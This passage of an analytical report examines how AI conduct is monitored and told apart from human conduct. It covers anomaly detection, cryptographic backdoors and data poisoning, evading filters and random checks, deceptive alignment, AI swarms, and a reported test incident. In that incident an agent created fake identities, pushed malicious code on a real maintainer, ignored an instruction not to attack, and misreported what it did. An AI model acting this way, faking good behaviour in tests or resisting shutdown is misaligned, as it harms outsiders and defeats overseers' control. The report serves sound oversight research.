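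This detector needs only five responses known to be human as its baseline. A little contamination did limited damage: when the researchers replaced one of the five with an AI response, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.73, and with two replaced it fell to 0.69. Obtaining human responses at all is a more serious problem, because a survey about this year's events cannot use responses from 2019 as its baseline.

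### A baseline taken from the model

A different kind of anomaly detection compares an AI model with its own past behaviour. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They call it mechanistic anomaly detection because it looks for changes in the mechanism that produces an output.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. An AI model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will take the diamond and tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one will happen.

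The proposed solution has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which the model predicted a picture of the diamond and nobody tampered with the cameras.
2. Find what inside the model accounts for its prediction in those cases.
3. In a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction.
4. If it does not, flag the case for someone to investigate.

People don't need to understand the explanation if software can check whether it still applies. A simple version of this check records the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Suppose a company uses a model to approve invoices, and in trusted cases two of these numbers rise and fall together. One reflects how well the invoice matches an order, and the other reflects how strongly the model favours approval. If a new invoice produces a low value for the match and a high value for approval, the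 combination is unusual even if each number is within its usual range. The software then flags the invoice, although the model's output, "Approved", could also have come from a human clerk.

This method does not depend on any difference between AI and people, so it could keep working even if the fourth premise of the necessity argument came true. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations. The developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model have that access, but a bank or forum that only receives an agent's requests does not.

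Early tests used models with a deliberately planted fault. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Mechanistic anomaly detection flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* later compared many detectors. Some separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on certain tasks, but none was reliable on all tasks. A fault that arises during ordinary training might also leave a less distinct trace than a planted one.

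ARC's larger aim is to define mathematically what it means for a model to produce an output for a particular reason. Xu discussed this work with Filan (2023), including the problem of relating anomalies to bad behaviour. For example, an invoice in Finnish might produce unusual activations only because all the trusted invoices were in English. If dangerous cases are rare, most flagged cases could be similarly harmless.

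The detector could also make the opposite mistake. If the model already approved invoices for a bad reason in the trusted cases, the detector would learn to treat that reason as normal. The bank had a similar problem when agents' activity entered its baseline, but it knew what its customers were supposed to be doing. A developer who trusts a case because its outcome looked right may be unable to tell that the model reached that outcome in the wrong way.

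### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

No practical test can detect some kinds of hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest developer could use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any machine-learning model.

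The supplier of a lender's model for judging loan applications could add a rule that approves any application signed with the supplier's private key. The lender could test the model on a billion applications and never trigger the rule, because it cannot forge the signature. This assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the lender can only submit applications and read the answers.

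A lender who could examine the model's workings might find the part that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some learning methods based on random features, even someone with the complete model and its training data could not detect the backdoor. The supplier plants it by tampering with the random numbers used in training. These methods are much simpler than the training of a modern language model, and the proof also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

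Like an undetectable watermark, such a backdoor can be found only with a secret key. Overseers might get help from the developer who holds a watermark's key, but they can't expect it from the holder of a backdoor's key, who is the person they need to stop.

Companies also put filters around a model to block harmful prompts and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter that treats the model as a black box can do this reliably in every case. A filter usually uses much less computing power than the model it protects, so a message can contain a meaning that the model can work out but the filter can't. The result does not rule out a monitor that reads the model's activations.

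Both works show that, in the worst case, a model or message can defeat every efficient test of a certain kind. They do not show that ordinary models do. The backdoor results also involve a person who designs the hidden rule and keeps the key. Neither work shows that a model could acquire such a rule by accident.

An attacker who cannot edit a model directly may still be able to poison its training data by adding examples that teach it to misbehave when it sees the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that the defender has a better chance when the attacker can convey the secret rule only through the labels on these examples. If training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it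 this way.

In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker, which is consistent with the proof. The proof assumes that the defender can see the model's weights and everything it receives as input, and that the model contains the whole rule. It also assumes that the defender has a representative set of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not, which is hard to obtain because a rare trigger might not appear until the attack. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can write the rule directly into the weights. Kaneko notes that Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that some backdoors chosen in this way are impossible to defend against.

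None of these limits depends on how human the model seems, since the lender knows it has bought an AI.

### Harmful acts and artificial actors

To prevent harm, a monitor has to distinguish harmful acts from harmless ones. This is a different task from distinguishing AI from people, and a monitor may be able to do either one without the other.

The classifier in *FP-Agent* recognises browsing agents whatever their purpose. An agent buying a concert ticket for a fan may click and scroll exactly like one buying for a tout, so the website could be certain that both were AI without knowing which purchase to block.

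Even knowing exactly who is acting may not be enough. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested fraud detection for agents that spend money. In six of its twenty types of fraud, the other party is who it claims to be. For example, a seller with the right web address and payment details may deliver a real service but charge too much for it. Having a person check each bill would cost about a dollar per bill, 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in the paper's data.

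Suppose somebody logs in to a company's payroll system and redirects the salaries of 200 employees to a single bank account. The login might have come from a dishonest manager, a thief with a stolen password or an AI agent, and it might be impossible to tell which from the typing or timing. Even if human and AI sessions were statistically identical, the change would be suspicious because hardly any legitimate session would include one like it. The company can stop the payments before it finds out who was responsible.

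Surveys are an exception, because an answer can do harm simply by coming from an AI. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an agent can answer questions about shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used any. The person who sent it only wanted to earn a few dollars. The answers may look normal, but the manufacturer learns nothing about its customers from them. An origin-neutral rule against careless or inconsistent answers would not help, so the manufacturer needs to know whether a human replied.

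## The argument that an AI indistinguishable from a human is as safe as one

Making AI conduct indistinguishable from human conduct might make AI safer, although this report has so far treated it as a problem for overseers. An AI that acts exactly like a careful bookkeeper will steal from the company just as rarely as the bookkeeper does. The mathematics of detection supports this argument, because an AI's chance of committing any kind of act can exceed a person's by at most the total variation distance (TV) between their conduct. Suppose one human bookkeeper in 1,000 embezzles money at some point, and the TV between the careers of human and AI bookkeepers is 0.002. Then at most three AI bookkeepers in 1,000 will embezzle.

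This guarantee depends on the TV between whole careers, which can be large even if single decisions look almost identical. If an AI does something no person would do in one decision out of a million, the TV for each decision is only one in a million, but over a million independent decisions the AI has a 63% chance of doing it at least once.

### An imitator that would not cause extinction

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), the computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter apply the idea to human extinction. They consider an imitation learner, an AI whose only training is to predict what a person would do in each situation, and which then does it. Their argument has four premises:

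1. An imitation learner aims to be indistinguishable from people, and an advanced one will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
4. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

They conclude that an advanced imitation learner would very likely not cause extinction, and that anyone who thinks otherwise should have to justify every step.

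The premise that no human has gained total control supports the argument less than it seems to. Perhaps nobody has done so only because nobody could, since many rulers have taken as much power as they could get. History would not show what a faithful imitation of a human would do with abilities that no ruler ever had. An accurate imitator may well have such abilities, because predicting someone's mistakes can require knowing both the right answer and how she will miss it. The argument is more convincing if the imitator also acts within human limits, but then its safety comes partly from weakness rather than good motives.

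The premise about extinction is harder to dispute, because almost anyone who accepted extinction would lose their own family and friends. But the premise does not rule out tyranny, which some humans have practised whenever they could. A faithful imitation of a ruthless person would be ruthless. In the online discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

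### Two ways an imitator might go wrong

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous anyway. In one of these, David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because people make decisions by planning, a model that imitates those decisions well should contain something like a planner. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description of human behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might adopt the first description and act on it. For example, a person who wants a cheap flight compares a few websites, but the surest way to get the lowest fare might be to take control of the airline.

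Cohen and Hutter answer that the data would contradict this description. People settle for good enough, and nobody plans a purchase by first taking over the world to make sure it succeeds. A learner that predicted such plans would be inaccurate. It might still model people as perfect planners only in the few situations where their choices happened to be optimal, but that would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the whole dataset.

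The argument from deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss. Hubinger and colleagues described the problem in 2019, mainly for AI that learns from rewards, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to AI that learns by imitation. Training adjusts a network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to what the human did. Suppose part of the network develops its own goal and works out that it is in training. That part could imitate people perfectly during training, so that training would leave it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal once people started using the model.

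Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, such a part would exist only because it helped the network predict people. It would never have observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so it would have no reason to expect that they later would. Second, training would tend to remove it. During training, the part only approves the network's imitation of a human, which "a rock could do". Its weights would be more useful for predicting people, so training would gradually repurpose them.

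The reply about expectations looks weaker for language models, because they learn from web text that includes many descriptions of how developers train and test them. A model could know these descriptions without applying them to itself, but knowing them is a first step toward doing so. The reply about wear depends on how the network is built, because a part that shares its weights with the imitation may be harder to remove. Cohen and Hutter think a more careful version of their reply also covers that case, but they do not call it conclusive.

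### Replacing everyone in charge

A more ambitious argument concludes that AI copies of people could safely run the world. It relies on a strong form of the Turing test:

1. For every human, there can be a machine whose outputs no detector can statistically tell from that person's. The detector may combine people and machines, as long as they perform no more than 10³⁵ calculations in total.
2. Suppose that such a machine replaces one decision-maker, such as the US president. If this made a detectable difference to what happened in the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the machine from the president.
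3. The assumption rules out any such detector, so the replacement makes no detectable difference.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next decision-maker, and to each one after that, until machines have replaced everyone with any influence.

The world would therefore turn out as it would have under human control. Officials could do this without literally replacing anyone, by sending the AI copies the same information that leaders receive and carrying out the copies' decisions.

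Under this argument, an AI is aligned if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as human government would have. This is a low standard, because human government has produced many wars. In a more demanding version, the AI copies the best possible team of up to ten billion humans, who need not be alive today. It's unclear where developers would get the data to copy someone who has never existed.

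The case for the assumption is that the brain performs a computation that another machine could also perform. This is a reason to think such copies are possible, but not that anyone knows how to build them.

### How small the differences would have to be

The proof resembles a hybrid argument in cryptography, which changes one system into another in many small steps and adds up the differences. Even differences too small to detect can add up. If each replacement changes the probabilities of outcomes by a total variation distance of at most ε, then *N* replacements can change them by up to *N* × ε. To keep this bound at or below 1% for ten billion replacements, ε must be at most 0.01/10,000,000,000, or one part in a trillion.

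The table shows how many trials a detector would need to notice differences of this size 95% of the time. In each trial, it observes either the person or the copy for a year. In the easy case, the copy sometimes does something the person never would, so a single instance exposes the copy. In the hard case, the copy does only things the person would do, but slightly too often or too rarely.

| People replaced | Largest TV allowed per person | Trials needed, easy case | Trials needed, hard case |
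|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 27 billion |
| 10 billion | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 2.7 trillion trillion |

In the proof, the detector is the rest of the world, so the computing budget has to cover everyone in it. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a common rough estimate, ten billion brains perform about 3 × 10³² in a year. The budget of 10³⁵ would then be enough for about 300 trials, or fewer if computers are counted too.

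With 300 trials, the detector could pick up a difference of 1% in the easy case but would miss much larger ones in the hard case. The assumption therefore allows each copy to differ from its original by about 1%, so the proof guarantees nothing after a hundred replacements.

This is the worst case, because errors in opposite directions might cancel out, although copies that developers made by the same method would probably share some errors. A defender of the proof could also choose a smaller detector that monitors only the copy's immediate surroundings. If each trial needed only as much computation as one brain performs in a year, the budget would allow about three trillion trials, enough for ten billion replacements in the easy case. But a detector that small might miss effects further away, such as a run on a foreign bank caused by a remark in a speech.

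The strong Turing test also compares people with copies over ordinary years, in which they may be sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk. Few of those years would include a nuclear alert, but a president's conduct during an alert could matter more than everything else the president did.

### A test that ends before deployment

A more basic objection is that people run tests before much is at stake. Suppose a bank tests applicants for honesty and hires one who passes, and he later steals its money. Being told that he had not really passed would be little comfort to the bank. If the bank had advertised the job on a forum for con artists, the test would have been almost worthless from the start. Similarly, an AI with its own goals could recognise a test, act like a human until it ended, and behave differently once it had real power.

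A defender of the proof can reply that such an AI does not meet the definition, which requires the copy to act as the person would in all circumstances, including when nobody is watching. The AI's later conduct would distinguish it from the person. On this view, passing the strong Turing test is a property that an AI has or lacks whether or not anyone measures it.

This reply keeps the proof valid but makes it much less useful. If passing the test means never acting differently from the person, nobody can know that an AI has passed until it has finished acting. Saying that an AI is safe if it passes is then close to saying that it is safe if it acts safely.

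The defender could also answer that developers could choose the smallest model that imitates the person. A hidden plan would take up extra space, so the smallest model would probably not contain one. Cohen and Hutter also rely on a preference for simplicity, which is a reasonable basis for expecting most imitators to be honest. But developers have no practical way to find the smallest model, and they often make models larger to improve them.

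If an AI acts acceptably in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, a tester can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of the same kind. This confidence does not extend to other kinds of situation, or to an AI that can recognise a test. Such a test would also not reveal a hidden rule like the backdoor in the lender's loan model.

Overseers could keep comparing the AI with people after it is in use. That would reveal some failures that an earlier test missed, but it would also be special oversight, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

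### Training an AI to be indistinguishable

Indistinguishability can also be the goal of training. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) connects imitation with generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The method trains a learner to act in ways that a detector cannot tell from an expert's behaviour.

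In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) notes that imitation was already common in image recognition, where systems copied the people who labelled pictures, and in translation, where they copied human translators. In *Against mimicry*, he explains that a "copycat" AI seems safe because it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. But he thinks the approach is seriously flawed because an AI usually cannot match a person exactly, and the closest match may be useless.

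His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a human demonstrator. The human stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot can knock the pile over just as the human does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. Always knocking the pile over would match the human's behaviour in 5% of attempts, while always stacking slowly would never match it. Training the robot to minimise the KL divergence from the human's behaviour would also teach it to fail every time. The human would much prefer the slow robot, which is safe and useful but very easy to tell from a human.

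*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the human should adapt too. A person and an AI both attempt a task, and a second AI, the evaluator, guesses which produced each result. The person has to complete the task while trying to look like the AI, and the AI tries to look like the person. In the blocks example, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then pass as human by completing the task.

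The AI can learn only what it and the person can both do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, neither can teach the other to move. It may also take work to find out which behaviors reveal that the person is human. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. The evaluator might then treat collecting a star as proof that the player is human, and the AI would waste time chasing stars instead of scoring points. The human can solve this by no longer collecting them.

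The evaluator also keeps the AI safe in this scheme. A person would be very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so if the evaluator can recognise such an action, it can tell that the AI chose it. The AI loses a point whenever the evaluator guesses correctly, so training steers the AI away from such actions.

Christiano's scheme continues after training, which partly answers the objection about tests before deployment. The AI takes most actions without review, but at random moments the system pauses before acting. The person then works out her own action without seeing the AI's choice, and the evaluator tries to tell the two apart. An AI that cannot predict which actions people will check cannot choose to misbehave only when unchecked.

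These checks are only as good as the evaluator. It can be much easier to change behaviour in a way that matters than to detect the change, because the AI needs only one method, while the evaluator has to consider them all. For example, a model could use the technique behind undetectable watermarks to hide instructions to another AI in text that passed every check. A random check can also come too late if a single unchecked action is enough to cause a disaster.

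### Models that learn from rewards

According to *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the main problem with mimicry is that imitating a person is often harder than reaching the goal another way. Developers who mainly want results therefore have a reason to use reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for success however it achieves it. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter limit their argument to imitation. They regard long-term planning agents that train "to be as competent as possible" as a serious extinction risk, and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators.

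Developers use reinforcement learning in post-training, so today's leading language models, including GPT-4.5, are not pure imitators. GPT-4.5 convinced most of Jones and Bergen's judges that it was the human, but passing as a person for five minutes does not show that a model would act as that person would if it controlled a bank account.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original predictive model, which should preserve some of the safety of imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty may not reliably control an advanced AI. A careful predictor stays uncertain about what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it assigns some probability to actions that nobody would take.

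Suppose the predictor gives such an action a probability of 1%. An AI that always takes the action has a KL divergence from the predictor of ln(100), or about 4.6. An AI whose writing diverges from the predictor's by 0.01 per word reaches the same total after about 460 words. The penalty for a single drastic act would therefore be about the same as the penalty for a page or so of text in a slightly unusual style.

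Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under this rule, the imitator asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of giving some probability to everything the person might conceivably do. They can prove limits on how far such an AI would depart from the trusted person's behaviour. But the ideal method requires far too much computation, so developers could only approximate it.

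### Whether safe AI needs human motives

If developers reward AI for results, its motives may be unlike a human's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such motives would be fatal to humanity. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs and disputes their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.

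On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. They think the world such an AI would most want has almost no value for humans, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but did not make people want this for its own sake, as became clear when contraception was invented. They also argue that among an AI's many preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so more resources would always be useful to it.

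Carlsmith accepts that AI may well have alien motives, and that slightly wrong values could ruin the future if an AI pursued them with unlimited power. But he thinks people should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to do things like resist shutdown or seize power, rather than AI they would trust with unlimited power. Its motives then only have to lead it to reject those options in the situations it actually meets.

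He illustrates this with two AI systems, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI might act strangely in some situations, but that doesn't mean it would lie in the ones that matter. Two honest people may disagree about what counts as a lie in a far-fetched case and still be equally trustworthy at work. Similarly, an image classifier can misclassify a doctored picture that wouldn't fool a human and still recognise cats in most new photographs.

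Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would have many more options than before. An AI might also get around a rule without breaking it. For instance, an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to gain power without lying.

Carlsmith takes the problem of loopholes seriously, but notes that it would also affect an AI with perfectly human ideals if that AI pursued a long-term goal and had many ways to take over. Human-like motives would therefore not be enough to make an AI safe. He thinks developers could reduce the problem of new situations by making an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it at that level before giving it more freedom. This would work only if the AI did not fake good behaviour in the tests, and he considers such faking a serious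 risk too.

The disagreement is partly about how far training has to generalise. Carlsmith notes that current models often behave well in situations that differ from their training, and that when they have deceived people or resisted shutdown, their goals have mostly been understandable to humans, such as finishing a task. He adds that this could change quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the move to superintelligence to be a much larger change than any current models have faced, so today's good behaviour reassures them less. Carlsmith agrees that relying on powerful AI with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, and wants researchers to use earlier AI systems to find an alternative.

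Human-like motives could even make an AI harder to oversee. Carlsmith observes that people generally resist being shut down, which for them means death, and having their values changed, which amounts to brainwashing. A faithful copy of a person would probably resist both as well. An overseer who needs to be able to stop or correct an AI would be better off with one that did not react this way.

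## What overseeing people relies on that AI systems lack

Even if developers built an AI whose every comment, decision and report could have come from a careful person, many of the institutions that keep people in check would still work badly on it. They rely on facts about people that no single output reveals. Each participant is only one person, who has to spend effort to act, makes different mistakes from other people, and has something to lose by breaking the rules.

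### One person, one vote

A ballot marked "yes" looks the same whoever cast it, so inspecting ballots for signs of a machine can't protect a vote. Elections rely on a register of voters, and less formal votes rely on the difficulty of one person posing as two.

If a forum votes 520 to 480 against a new rule, someone with 50 extra accounts can reverse the result. This is called a Sybil attack, and language models make it easier. It is also unclear how the forum should count AI participants, since the same model can run as one agent or as ten thousand, and ten thousand copies may represent only one opinion. A personhood credential would let the forum count each person once, but Douceur showed that this requires an authority that checks people.

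### What effort used to show

Before an American government agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and invite comments. The agency is supposed to judge the comments by their arguments rather than their number. But officials can also infer from a long, specific letter that its writer cared enough to spend an evening on it.

If a comment takes half an hour to write, 10,000 comments take 5,000 hours of work, which rarely happens unless many people feel strongly. With a model that writes a comment for one cent, one person can produce 10,000 for $100. An official who spends three minutes on each will need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, to read them.

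If AI systems sent an agency many comments on a proposed regulation, the agency would no longer know how many people shared a concern, even if each comment were as sensible as a human one and some contained good arguments. Officials might also run out of time before they reached the letter from someone the regulation would ruin. Having a model sort the comments would save time but would not tell officials how many people were behind them.

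### Five reviewers or one

Scientific journals send a paper to several reviewers because one may notice an error that another misses. If five reviewers each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a paper is sound, and their errors are independent, an editor who follows the majority will be right 94% of the time.

Five identical copies of an AI reviewer that is also right 80% of the time will always agree, so their majority is right 80% of the time and the editor gains nothing from using more than one. Reading the reports one by one would not reveal the problem, since each could be as good as a human report and indistinguishable from one.

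Real reviewers fall between these cases. The middle column of the table assumes that the reviewers all give the same verdict on a random 40% of papers and judge the rest independently.

| Reviewers | Independent errors | Shared verdict on 40% of papers | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 92% | 80% |

If reviewers make errors independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If their errors are partly shared, that probability never exceeds 92%, because extra reviewers cannot correct a mistake that they all make.

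### How much models share their errors

An editor might try to avoid the problem by using models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

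The nine models were right about 67% of the time on average. Their majority answer was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had made the same number of errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but with independent errors there would have been fewer than one such question on average. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

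Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation here was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. By the same formula, a panel of any size with this correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

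People share errors too. Kohli estimates that human annotators' answers to the same questions were worth 5.8 independent votes. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most people, and about half of the mistakes on questions that every model got wrong came from seeing a contradiction where most people did not. The models may have read the sentences more strictly. Even then, an institution that wanted several readings would have received only one from them.

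*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject, covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people too. But one pair, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

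Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

Newer results fit this pattern. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a calculation that already allowed for correlation between pairs of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

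Asking how confident the models are may not help. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, they were highly confident in it, though the comparison used only 46 questions.

AI reviewers could still be more accurate than people. Five copies of a model that is right 99% of the time would beat the 94% accuracy of the panel of five independent humans. But the copies would all make their errors on the same papers, so a second panel of the same model would not catch them.

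The loss of second opinions also affects people whom institutions judge. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer had a randomly chosen model rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had ranked them at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Random ranking is an unfair comparison, because some applicants are unsuitable and good employers would all reject them. Still, a suitable applicant whom one human recruiter misjudges can usually hope that the next will judge them correctly.

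### Groups that stand out when their members do not

Similarity between models makes a panel of them less reliable, but it can also make a group of AI accounts easier to find. Suppose each member of a forum supports half of all proposals and opposes the rest. People decide separately, while an operator's bots all take the same side, which the operator picks at random for each proposal.

Nobody could identify one of these bots from its own votes, however many it cast, because the total variation distance between its record and a person's is 0. But two people agree on only half of the proposals, while two bots agree on all of them, so the distance for a pair of accounts on a single proposal is 0.5. For ten accounts it is 0.998, because ten people would all agree by chance on only about one proposal in 512. The theorem about many samples requires some difference between single samples, but these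 bots differ from people only in how their votes relate to one another.

Timing and wording can link accounts in the same way. A moderator may find nothing odd about one comment posted at 3:12, but be suspicious if 40 accounts always join discussions within ten minutes of each other or keep making the same unusual mistake.

The difficulty is knowing which accounts to compare. A forum with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs. If even one in a million pairs of unrelated members looks coordinated, a search of every pair will turn up about 50 innocent pairs.

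Operators can also make their accounts less alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that work together, adapt and imitate human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies their work to Africa, defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adjust to the response they get, and pursue, with some independence from their operator, a common goal of influencing people. This definition distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from invented personas that humans still direct.

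These properties make a swarm harder to detect than its predecessors. A search for duplicates will catch a botnet that posts one message a thousand times, but each agent in a swarm can have its own history and style. If moderators ban several accounts for posting at the same hour, the others can spread out their posts.

However, a swarm of AI accounts cannot easily hide its purpose. The blog post *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* recommends looking for an unusual number of new identities that all support one contested request. It argues that searches for shared internet addresses or similar writing will miss AI accounts with distinct and consistent personalities. The advice is untested but makes sense, because accounts that behaved like unrelated people would achieve very little. On an evenly divided question, 100 of them would add about 50 votes to each side.

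They have to favour one side to change the result. If 60 of the 100 supported the proposal, they would add 20 votes to its margin, and a random group of 100 members would include at least 60 supporters about 3% of the time. If all 100 supported it, nobody could attribute that to chance. More influence therefore brings a greater risk of discovery, so an operator may settle for a small effect on a close vote.

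A sudden wave of similar opinions can come from people as well as from AI. A trade union that emails its members before a vote will produce one, and those members have every right to coordinate. Moderators who find such a wave still have to learn whether a separate person is behind each account.

### The second developer who did not exist

In July 2026, an AI agent invented people to pressure a real person during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

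One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. SecurityBrief UK reports that when the maintainer did not accept the code, the agent opened another account, posed as an independent developer and endorsed its own submission. After a further rejection, it called the malicious code an accident, made superficial changes and tried again. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also told a maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer still refused the code.

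A second developer's endorsement is useful to a maintainer because that developer has normally looked at the code separately. Here the endorsement added no information, however competent and human it sounded. The opposite confusion also arose when one agent left accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents took over those accounts. Anyone who judged such an account by its record would have been treating several agents as one.

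AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

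The institute accepted part of the blame. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it seem impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Constantin reports that the company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

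During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the model's reasoning by replaying the situation in a safe simulation. They added up to 16 corrections to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 corrections. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25.

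When the researchers gave Mythos 5 enough corrections and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Employers and licensing boards question people about the rules because the answers are some guide to how they will behave. People also break rules they can recite, but in these replays the model's answers were almost no guide to its behavior.

The institute's researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". Its invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the human maintainer was simulated, which allowed it to carry on with the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

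In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and five of the seven other models did so at least once. Newer Claude models attacked much less often. They also suspected an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising a test.

### Who has something to lose

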